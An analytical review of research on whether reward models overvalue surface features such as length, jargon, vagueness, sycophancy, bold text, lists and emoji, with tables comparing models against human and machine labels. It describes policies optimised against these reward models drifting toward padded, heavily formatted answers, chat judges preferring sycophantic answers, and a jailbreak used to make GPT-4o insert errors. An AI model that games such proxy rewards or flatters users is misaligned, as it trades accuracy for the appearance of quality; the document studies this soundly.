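A reward model may represent quality less accurately than length, because checking a proof or a factual claim is harder than measuring how long a text is. Moya and colleagues built a similar imbalance into an experiment with a small neural network, using labels that depended on a hidden quality score. The network received ten causal features that tracked the score with a noise level of 1.0, along with several spurious ones, including a shortcut with a noise level of only 0.15. When they reversed the spurious correlations at test time, accuracy was about 25%, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, because the shortcut had been the better measure of quality during training. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy on the reversed test reached about 70%.

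Sometimes the data cannot separate two features. In another of their simulations, the spurious feature changed only when one particular quality feature changed, and by the same amount, so no number of comparisons could show which of the two mattered. If both weights start at zero, training gives them identical updates, and they end up splitting the effect equally.

Too little data is a different problem, because the condition at the optimum then holds for the training sample and not for the population. In the example where the model has a perfect measure of quality, the weight on length would typically differ from zero by about 0.09 with 1,000 pairs and 0.03 with 10,000. The error is as likely to be negative as positive, so by itself it doesn't favour long answers, but a model with many features can fit enough chance patterns to become overconfident.

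Stopping training early shifts the weights in a more consistent direction. At the start of training, every predicted probability is one half, so each weight moves in proportion to μ, and length gains weight just because chosen answers tend to be longer. If both weights in the same example start at zero and training proceeds in small steps, the weight on length climbs to about 0.23, when the weight on quality is near 0.6, and later returns to zero. Real networks may also learn some features sooner than others.

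An experiment by Moya and colleagues fits this pattern. They generated labels from a Bradley–Terry model that used only quality features, and made the spurious features correlate with the quality features. During training, the spurious weights rose above their predicted size, then fell, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. They attribute this to margins becoming too large for the small-margin approximation to hold. But at the exact optimum for these labels, the spurious weights are zero apart from sampling error, so their decline suggests that training had not converged.

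Limiting the size of the weights can have a similar effect, which persists however long training continues. If the square root of the sum of the squared weights cannot exceed 0.5, the best weights in the example are 0.47 for quality and 0.16 for length, because splitting the weight between two correlated features gives a lower loss than putting it all on one. Moya and colleagues set such a limit at 1 in a simulation where labels depended only on quality. When the correlation was reversed, accuracy stayed just below chance with up to 50,000 pairs. The limit probably does not fully explain this result, because in the two-feature example quality keeps the larger weight, which would keep accuracy above chance.

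Finally, a reward model may score answers unlike those it learned from, because a policy under optimisation soon writes other kinds of answers. The condition at the optimum holds for pairs like the training pairs. Take again the model that judges quality correctly in 80% of pairs, and suppose padding has become so common that the longer answer is better only half the time. Labellers would now choose the longer answer in 50% of pairs, while the model would give it an average chance of 60%. The model would therefore exaggerate length on these new answers, even though it matched its training labels exactly.

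## Do trained reward models favour surface features more than people do?

The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured length, jargon and vagueness more than people did. They favoured structure about as much as people did, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) slightly less. These results alone don't show that training exaggerated a preference, because the people who judged the test pairs did not label the training data.

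### What the judges compared

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested each feature with 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, of which 78 were written by people and 22 were generated. They reasoned that a scientific question needs a specific answer, so preferring a vague one would be a clear fault.

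GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer twice, following the RATE method. The second rewrite often did more than undo the first. For jargon, GPT-4o had to use simple language that a non-expert could easily understand, so people chose between technical prose and deliberately plain prose. For vagueness, it had to give more depth on the most relevant point. For structure, the second prompt in the appendix is the same as the one for sycophancy, an instruction to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, since that prompt would have left the lists in both versions.

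The four reward models ranged from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and all were trained on the Skywork collection of preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes this collection. The table shows the models' average results beside the majority vote of three people on each pair.

| Feature | People preferred more of it | Reward models preferred more of it | Models disagreed with the majority |
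|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about as often as the models | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 26–44% (inferred) |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | roughly 10–20% (inferred) | about 61% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less often than people | 40.6% |

On average across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of pairs, and their skew differed from people's by 20.5 percentage points. The inferred entries follow from these two averages.

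The models slightly preferred the plainer version, choosing jargon in 47.5% of pairs, but people disliked jargon much more and chose it in only 20.9%. If the models' choices were independent of people's, the two would disagree on 48.5% of pairs. They disagreed at least that often, so the models' choices gave almost no information about which technical answers people would accept. For structure, the same calculation gives a disagreement rate of about 19%, and the models disagreed with people less often than that.

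The result for length can't be explained by counting only which version scores higher, although doing so can make a calibrated model look more extreme than people. Most people preferred the shorter version, so a calibrated model that gave every pair the same probability would always choose it, but these models usually chose the longer one. The 26-point gap is also larger than the sampling error. The same reasoning applies to jargon and vagueness.

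Layout may also partly explain why models chose the vague answer in 89.5% of pairs. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is a bulleted list with a heading for each point and a closing summary, while the specific answer is ordinary prose. The researchers judged this feature themselves, and were presumably better than most readers at ignoring the layout.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three general chat models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge the pairs. The chat models differed from people most on length and vagueness, and they preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. They are not reward models trained on the Skywork pairs, so a preference for long or vague answers can evidently arise in other ways. Liu and colleagues built their reward models from chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it, so the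 reward models may have had some of these preferences before they were trained on the Skywork labels.

### Comparing the models with their training labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs to look for the source of the preferences. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

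The rise from 65.5% in the labels to 89.5% in the models may not be amplification, because people who judged the same test pairs chose the structured version about as often as the models did. A calibrated model could also produce the rise, since skew counts only which version scores higher, not by how much.

The human votes probably exceed 65.5% for two reasons. With three voters, the majority will favour the structured version 89.5% of the time if each person has only an 80% chance of preferring it. The rest of the difference may come from the pairs themselves. Two ordinary answers differ in many ways, and a list can't make up for a wrong answer. The test pairs differ in little besides layout, so layout affects the choice more. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable.

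The jargon results don't suggest that training exaggerated the labels, since the models' 47.5% is below the 54.4% in the labels. Jargon in ordinary answers may accompany expertise, so a model could learn from such labels without valuing jargon for its own sake. The models favour jargon more than the judges did, but the judges were crowd workers choosing between a version for experts and one for everyone else.

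The correlation between the difference in length and the choice was −0.09 for the human judges and +0.67 for the reward model. In the training labels, it was close to the human figure. If longer answers did not win more often in the training data, the model's preference for them cannot be an exaggeration of the raw association, because exaggerating a negative correlation would make it more negative (tripling −0.09 gives −0.27).

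The same objection applies to the paper's headline averages over all five features, −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the model. People tended, weakly, to reject the features, while the model tended to choose them. Dividing one average by the other hides this difference in direction and suggests only that the features predict the model's choices three times as well as people's.

The correlations are also hard to reconcile with the skews. If the order of the two versions is random and every pair differs by the same amount, then

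correlation = 2 × skew − 1

which gives +0.20 for the models' preference for length and −0.33 for people's. The reported values of +0.67 and −0.09 must therefore depend on how much longer the longer version was, or on which model produced the choices. The abstract describes the correlations as those of one strong reward model, whereas the 60.1% is an average of four.

### Who labelled the Skywork data?

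Bharadwaj and colleagues call the training labels human, but people's preferences decided fewer than one in ten. Liu and colleagues list the sources of the original 81,973 pairs:

| Part of the collection | Pairs | Share | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | 72.6% | Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People's ratings of helpfulness |
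| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | A rule about when to refuse |

Liu and colleagues list WildGuardMix as human-annotated too, but they ranked the responses in each pair themselves, preferring a refusal if the request was harmful and a compliant answer if it was not. They then kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model ranked correctly. The four models in the test were trained on a later release that leaves out about 5,000 of the Magpie pairs. Removing those pairs raises HelpSteer2's share only to about 9%, so a random sample of 2,500 pairs would include perhaps 230 that record a person's preference.

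The 65.5% and 54.4% therefore mostly describe ArmoRM's choices. It scored five answers to each Magpie prompt, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected ones. These labels can still be used to measure amplification, since a model can exaggerate a machine's preferences as easily as a person's. But their source matters for the claim that training turns a slight human preference into a strong one. If ArmoRM had already exaggerated a preference in the human labels it was trained on, the Skywork data would contain that exaggeration, and a model that merely copied it would look biased compared with people.

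The mixture may also explain how a model could learn to favour longer answers from labels that do not favour them overall. When a request is harmful, the winning answer in WildGuardMix is a refusal, which is usually short. OffsetBias is partly meant to counter the impression that longer answers are better, and its rejected answers look well made but contain specific errors. These two parts could cancel out a preference for longer answers in Magpie. A reward model can easily distinguish a request for a bomb recipe from an ordinary question, so it could learn to reward short answers to the first and long answers to the second. The length test used only ordinary questions. Calculating the correlation separately for each part of the collection would show whether this happened.

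Human labels from ordinary conversations do lean towards length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate in which a language model following a principle of preferring longer answers matched 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, which also supplied the test questions for length. Yet the judges in the test preferred the shorter version in two thirds of the pairs. The people and the answers were different, but the results are what we would expect if people like longer answers for their content and dislike the extra words. A reward model that judges content poorly would then learn to reward the extra words themselves.

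*Reward Bias Substitution* also cites Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) for the claim that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight length skew in preference data. But RLHF includes a search for high-reward answers, which can make them longer even when the reward is calibrated.

### Training against the features

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the excess preferences. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model to score the original chosen answer above the altered one, using 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena so that the features would appear at a realistic rate.

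On average, disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the difference in skew from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The changes for each feature, in percentage points, were uneven:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in disagreement | 95% confidence interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
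| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The models had not originally favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so reducing these preferences moved the models further from people's.

This kind of overcorrection is likely because the feature always appears in the losing answer of the new pairs, so each pair lowers the feature's weight, however low it already is. Ties, by contrast, stop lowering the weight once it reaches zero. The altered pairs don't show how much people like a list, so the final preference depends largely on how many pairs the developer adds and how long training continues.

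For length, the models' skew moved more than halfway towards people's, but the models still disagreed with people about as often as before. If every change was a switch from the longer version to the shorter one, about 61% of the switches made the model agree with the majority. Since people preferred the shorter version in 66% of all pairs, penalising length regardless of content would have done about as well. The models' preference for long answers seems to have weakened without much improvement in their ability to detect padding.

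Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained against length, jargon and vagueness together, which reduced the skews to 45.2% for length, just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness. The average score on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models rank a known better answer above a worse one, fell by about 0.9%. They acknowledge that RewardBench is a coarse measure. The reductions for jargon and vagueness do not show where those preferences came from, because training on pairs like these would reduce a preference whether it came from the original chat model or the Skywork labels.

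### The same pairs, seen and unseen

Verhoeven and colleagues come closer to comparing reward models with their own training labels. They used PRISM and Community, two collections whose labels come from people judging answers in their own conversations with chatbots. They trained the same small reward model, built on Llama-3.2-1B, on 25 subsets of each collection. Each pair of answers was in 20 subsets and missing from the other five. For every pair, they compared the average probability that the model gave to the person's choice when it had trained on that pair and when it had not, and counted the difference as memorisation.

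They then measured 84 features of each answer and trained another network to predict these probabilities from the features. Differences in length and complexity mattered more for unseen pairs than for seen ones. The reward model usually did well on a pair it hadn't seen if the person had chosen the longer or more complex answer, but it had to memorise pairs where the person had chosen the simpler one. In PRISM, the most memorised pairs tended to have short chosen answers, some only one word long. Similarly, the models predicted that compliant answers would win and memorised the cases where a refusal won. A larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

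A calibrated model would also show this pattern, which Verhoeven and colleagues describe as overgeneralising a simple rule. The length principle cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* matched 57.7% of the human labels in PRISM. Suppose a reward model gives the longer answer a 57.7% chance of winning in every unseen pair. It then gives the person's choice a probability of 0.577 when the longer answer won and 0.423 when the shorter one did. If training on a pair raises either probability to 0.9, the memorisation scores are 0.32 and 0.48, so the exceptions need more memorising even though the model hasn't exaggerated the preference for length.

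A proper test needs the average probability that the models assigned to the longer answer in unseen pairs, and the 25 training runs contain it. An average of 58% in PRISM would mean the models had learned the preference for longer answers at about its true strength, while 70% would mean they had exaggerated it.

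## Do reward models overvalue lists, bold text and emoji?

Most reward models that researchers have tested strongly prefer bold text, and many prefer lists. Their preferences on emoji vary. It is harder to establish whether training exaggerated these preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures. It first appeared in September 2024 and tested models from that year.

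### One model and its own labels

Zhang and colleagues counted how often each format appears in the chosen and rejected answers of several preference collections. They also made 200 counterfactual pairs per format by removing the format from answers that contained it. One of the reward models they tested, FsfairX, was trained on RLHFlow, a mixture of 700,000 preference pairs. Their counts include RLHFlow, so FsfairX can be compared with its own training labels.

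The counts don't show how often the formatted answer won when only one answer in a pair had the format. If the format appears in a share c of chosen answers and r of rejected ones, and independently in the two answers of a pair, that figure is

c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + r(1 − c)]

Answers to the same prompt probably tend to share formats, in which case the true figures are further from 50% than these estimates.

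| Format | In chosen answers | In rejected answers | Labels favoured it (estimate) | FsfairX favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.40% | 1.74% | 58% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 59% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 53% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure, …") | 5.58% | 5.19% | 52% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 49% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 45% | 15% |

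The model leans the same way as its labels on all six formats. It chose the emoji version only 15% of the time, which is a strong bias against emoji, although Zhang and colleagues say the model is biased on every format except emoji and exclamation marks. The result for exclamation marks also makes sense, because chosen answers contained one slightly less often than rejected answers, even though they were about 20% longer and so had more room for one.

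For lists, links and affirmative openings, any exaggeration is probably modest. If FsfairX were almost certain of every choice it made, its average probability for the version with a list would be 68.5%, compared with an estimated 59% in the labels. Smaller margins would bring that average closer to 50%. For bold text, the average could be almost anywhere from 50% to 95.5%, and the uncertainty is similar for emoji and exclamation marks. Settling the question would require the margins, but Zhang and colleagues report only wins.

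The way they built the pairs may also have inflated some preferences. The plain version is always the edited one, so any clumsiness left by the edit favours the formatted version. Deleting bold markers does little damage to the text, but turning a list into prose may do more.

### What people and GPT-4 preferred

Zhang and colleagues did not ask people to judge the counterfactual pairs. Their closest human comparison comes from 49,865 Chatbot Arena votes, in which users compared ordinary answers. In the next table, the GPT-4 Turbo and ArmoRM columns show results for the counterfactual pairs, and a tie counts as half a win.

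| Format | Arena answers with it, chosen / rejected | People favoured it (estimate) | GPT-4 Turbo favoured it | ArmoRM favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7.61% / 4.54% | 63% | 89.5% | 98% |
| Lists | 38.84% / 31.67% | 58% | 71–76% | 50.5% |
| Links | 1.20% / 1.08% | 53% | 87.25% | 27% |
| Affirmative opening | 7.30% / 6.45% | 53% | 88.75% | 28.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.52% / 15.77% | 55% | 80.5% | 34.5% |
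| Emoji | 0.73% / 0.62% | 54% | 86.75% | 55% |

GPT-4 Turbo's figure for lists is a range because the paper's main results and its appendix disagree. According to the appendix, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the list in 44.5% of pairs and the plain version in 2.5%, and called the rest ties. A reward model almost never gives two answers the same score, so it would have scored one answer higher in nearly all of those tied pairs.

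ArmoRM, whose scores decided most of the Skywork labels, strongly preferred bold text but was indifferent to lists. The lean towards structured answers in those labels may therefore come from the bold text or better content that accompanies lists. OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX with further training to reduce other biases. It preferred bold text less often than FsfairX did (77.5% against 95.5%) but preferred lists more often (84% against 68.5%).

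### How few pairs contain an emoji?

In RLHFlow, emoji appear in 0.49% of the 700,000 chosen answers (3,430) and 0.61% of the rejected answers (4,270). At most 7,700 pairs, or about 1%, can therefore show whether emoji help or hurt. The difference of 840 is too large to be chance, but the data come from a mixture of sources, and the difference could reflect where the emoji appeared.

The Arena votes are much weaker evidence. About 364 chosen answers and 309 rejected ones contained emoji, a difference of 55. Chance alone would often produce a difference of 26, and the observed difference would have disappeared if 28 of the nearly 50,000 votes had gone the other way.

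The first version of *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) put the share of chosen Arena answers with emoji at 0.073%, a tenth of the 0.73% in the later version. The lower figure would mean only 36 answers, and people would seem to dislike emoji strongly. Both versions conclude that people do not share GPT-4's preference for emoji, which fits the first figure but not the second. If 0.73% is correct, these votes show a slight preference for emoji or none.

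The labels contain so little evidence about emoji that a reward model's preference for or against them may depend heavily on the language model it started from. FsfairX preferred the emoji version in 15% of pairs, ArmoRM in 55%, and Skywork-Critic, a language model trained to compare two answers, in 97.25%.

### The Arena regressions

The operators of Chatbot Arena have estimated the effect of format in another way. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks chatbots on the site:

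log-odds(A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here β is the strength of the chatbot that wrote each answer, each z describes a difference in style, and each γ is that feature's coefficient. For length, z is a rescaled version of

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and the counts of lists, headers and bold passages get the same treatment. Because each chatbot has its own β, a strong chatbot that always uses bold does not by itself make bold look effective. The γ for bold depends mainly on whether the same chatbot does better when it uses more bold than usual against the same opponent.

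Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, repeated the regression in April 2025 with emoji and tone added.

| Feature | Length and formats together, 2024 | Formats only, 2024 | Length only, 2024 | With emoji and tone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – | 0.014 |
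| Emoji | – | – | – | −0.004 |

If the rescaling divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, each coefficient is the change in log-odds for a difference of one standard deviation. Between equally strong chatbots, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists would win 50.8% of the time. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the equation leaves out length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

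Coefficients per standard deviation can make a rare format look weaker than it is. When only one answer uses bold, the ratio is 1 or −1, however many words are bold. This happened in roughly 11% of pairs in the Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues counted, so the standard deviation is about 0.34. An answer with the only bold text is therefore about three standard deviations above zero, which adds 0.056 to its log-odds and gives it a 51.4% chance of winning. The same correction for emoji gives about 49%. Even with the correction, people's preference for bold is tiny once length and the chatbot's strength are held fixed, whereas bold's win rate in the raw votes is 63%.

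These estimates are observational. LMSYS warn that length may accompany real quality, for instance when an answer to a reasoning question explains its steps. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows how such correlations can mislead, because voters favoured longer and more formatted answers but also answers that took longer to load. Controlling for Markdown, the notation chatbots use for bold, headers and lists, still changed the rankings. OpenAI's o3, which often returned text without formatting, rose from ninth to fifth.

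The regression implies that a reward model calibrated to Arena votes should give bold text a margin of about 0.06 when nothing else differs, which future tests can use as a benchmark. The 95.5% for FsfairX does not rule out such a small margin.

### Adding a few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues also removed every pair with bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, and trained a reward model on the rest. Then they added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted one always labeled as better.

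| Added pairs, as a share of the training set | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The collection had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs or fewer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small amount of biased data can create a strong bias. This is a danger for developers, but it isn't amplification, because only the added pairs provided evidence about the format, and the format won in all of them. A model that had learned this pattern perfectly would prefer the format 100% of the time.

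Another of their reward models, trained without removing formatted answers, preferred bold in 89.0% of pairs and lists in 92.5%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports the same two figures for a model it describes as trained partly on artificial pairs favouring bold and lists. These are probably the earlier results reprinted, not an independent replication. If the description of the training data is right, the figures also can't show how a model trained only on ordinary labels would behave.

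### What happens when a policy seeks the reward

To test how these preferences affect a policy, Zhang and colleagues trained policies using the reward model whose training data had 0.7% added bold pairs and 1.4% added list pairs. They started from a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold. In offline DPO, this model wrote five answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy was trained on those pairs. Iterative DPO did this in three rounds, with new answers from the updated policy each time. All the methods made the same number of requests to the reward model. The last two rows show policies from earlier work that started from the same model but used reward models trained on more preference data.

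| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| RLHFlow's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| OpenRLHF's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Offline DPO increased lists much more than bold text, probably because the reward model can only reward formats that the policy already uses. If 0.37% of answers contain bold text, fewer than 2% of prompts will have it in any of their five answers. Once a first round of training makes bold text more common, the reward model can choose from many more answers that contain it in later rounds.

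Even a small, calibrated preference can accumulate over training, so the growth does not show how much the reward model exaggerated the preference in its labels. The growth also did not come entirely at the expense of quality. The iterative policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1%, but GPT-4 judges that test and has its own preference for formatting.

Best-of-n sampling had a smaller effect. With the same reward model and the ordinary chat version of Llama-3-8B, the share of answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased to 256, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The rise in bold is modest for a reward model that preferred the bold version in 83% of counterfactual pairs. If the rewards of bold and plain answers follow bell curves of equal width, and every prompt has the same mix of the two, bold answers need to score only about an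 eighth of a standard deviation higher on average to produce this rise. The true gap could be larger if many prompts produce only bold answers or only plain ones, because best-of-n sampling can't change the share of bold on those prompts.

Formatting also became more common when Zhang and colleagues used the reward model trained without any bold text or lists. That model may have valued other qualities of the formatted answers, or it may have kept a slight preference for formatting from the chat model it was built on.

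### Newer reward models

Bold text was rare in the training data behind the 2024 results, but chatbots that year already used it heavily. Zhang and colleagues found bold in 54% to 96% of answers from high-ranking models on AlpacaEval. Preference datasets built from such answers contain far more examples of bold, so what a newer reward model learns about it depends less on a few pairs.

In the clearest later comparison with people, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) found that four reward models favoured structure about as often as people did. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models give higher scores to text that a particular language model would be unusually likely to write. This stylistic familiarity, which includes word choice as well as format, accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and for 4% to 16% in individual models. The result is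 a correlation, so some of it may reflect quality.

Developers still treat formatting as a problem. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets bold text and exclamation marks, among other features, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses a test that pits length and formatting against correctness. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from recent Arena votes, keeping only pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. Such a test shows whether a model can recognise when voters preferred the shorter answer, but a low score does not prove exaggeration. Even a model that gave length and formatting exactly the weight that voters do would do worse on these pairs than on ordinary ones, because the test leaves out every pair in which the longer answer won.

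## Do reward models prefer long wrong answers to short right ones?

Most of the reward models tested in 2024 preferred long wrong answers to short right ones, at least when the wrong answer was also better formatted. The best recent models rarely do, and some of them score a right answer lower if it is padded.

Questions with a definite answer avoid a problem with the earlier tests, where a reward model that favoured jargon more than a group of judges did might have learned from people with different tastes. If the correct answer to a sum is 42, a solution that gives 36 is worse, however detailed its explanation. But a reward model that prefers the wrong solution may be either favouring length or failing to detect the error.

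### The equal-length control

To separate these causes, a researcher needs to know how often the model ranks a right answer above a wrong one of the same length. Suppose each question has a short right answer, a long right answer, a short wrong answer and a long wrong answer. One reward model favours the right answer by odds of 4 to 1 when the lengths match, and the longer answer by 4 to 1 when both are right or both are wrong. If these odds multiply, the model favours a long right answer over a short wrong one by 16 to 1, but is equally likely to rank a short right answer above or below a long wrong one. The table compares this model with two others that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

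| Share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher | Both short | Both long | Right long, wrong short | Right short, wrong long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots errors, favours length | 80% | 80% | 94% | 50% |
| Misses errors, ignores length | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Misses errors, favours length | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |

One of the top two models ignores length, but the last column alone makes them look equally biased. Length has the same effect on the top and bottom models. The bottom one looks far more biased towards length because it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which lowers its score.

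### Padded solutions to school mathematics

*One Bias After Another* includes this control in a test on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and from each set of attempts the researchers took one right solution and one wrong one. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The researchers then had the same model write longer versions of the right solutions, averaging 477 words.

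Five reward models compared the wrong solution with each version of the right one. Three belong to the series that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes. The oldest is the DeBERTa model, from 2023.

| Reward model | Right solution of ordinary length wins | Padded right solution wins | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
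| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa performed at chance when the solutions were similar in length, so its 83.7% score reflects a preference for long solutions rather than an ability to do the arithmetic. The researchers never padded the wrong solutions, but if they had, DeBERTa would presumably have chosen them over ordinary right ones about 84% of the time.

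The four newer models could tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but padding made them less likely to choose the right solution. *One Bias After Another* attributes this to developers curating the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, which may have overcorrected. The rewrites may also have been worse, because Llama produced them after the check for correctness and may have introduced mistakes. All four models still chose the padded right solution more than half the time, although AllenAI's only barely did.

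The newer models do not penalize length in general. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, rewards rose with length for all five models, with correlations from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. Those figures pool answers to different prompts, some of which need longer answers than others. When the researchers used a different set of prompts and compared 64 answers to each one, the absolute value of the correlation averaged only 0.10.

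### Right and wrong answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also gave the wrong answers the advantage of style. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answers about facts, mathematics and programming, so the right answers did not come from a better writer. For 183 factual questions, the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's training) to make GPT-4o insert errors, and people checked the results. For 529 mathematics problems and 228 programming tasks, they sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. Another 441 questions are about whether a model should refuse a request. An uncensored version of Llama wrote the wrong answers for the 284 harmful requests among them.

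Each answer comes in a concise version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per question:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Right answer detailed | easy | normal | hard |
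| Right answer detailed and formatted | easy | easy | normal |

The normal setting is the equal-length control. In mathematics, right and wrong solutions average 319 and 321 tokens in the concise style and 720 each in the formatted style. But in the factual questions, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the right ones. The hard setting combines length with formatting, so it can't separate their effects.

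The top model in the original results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard. Liu and colleagues stress that the last figure is worse than guessing. It would have been lower still without the questions about refusals, on which the model did well in every setting:

| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
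| Mathematics | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Programming | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |

On factual questions, the model usually recognised the right answer when both answers had the same style, but it chose the wrong one in two thirds of the hard pairs. Style evidently outweighed errors that the model could often detect. In programming it could barely detect the errors, so even a weak preference for style would have decided its choice in many pairs.

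On the factual questions, taste may still explain a little of the preference for long wrong answers. The concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the formatted wrong ones average 489, so a reader might forgive one false statement in an answer that covers much more. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to choose between the two. Readers have less reason to forgive a wrong sum or a program that fails its tests.

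### Better at spotting errors, or less drawn to style?

The four-cell example suggests a way to separate error detection from the effect of style in RM-Bench scores. The log-odds of the normal accuracy measure how well a model detects errors. Half the difference between the log-odds of the easy and hard accuracies measures the effect of style. These estimates are rough because the published scores average over subjects. The scores also measure how often the model chooses correctly, not the size of its reward margins.

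| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Spotting errors | Pull of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 0.17 | 1.80 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.79 | 0.79 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 2.94 | 0.81 |
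| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (experimental) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 3.44 | 0.52 |

The experimental model in the last row has the best scores. They come from its developers, but *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) still describes the series as the state of the art in resisting length and formatting bias. On this scale, the pull of style is roughly half what it was in the 2024 Skywork model, and the ability to spot errors is more than three times as high. Better error detection therefore accounts for about four fifths of the improvement on hard pairs.

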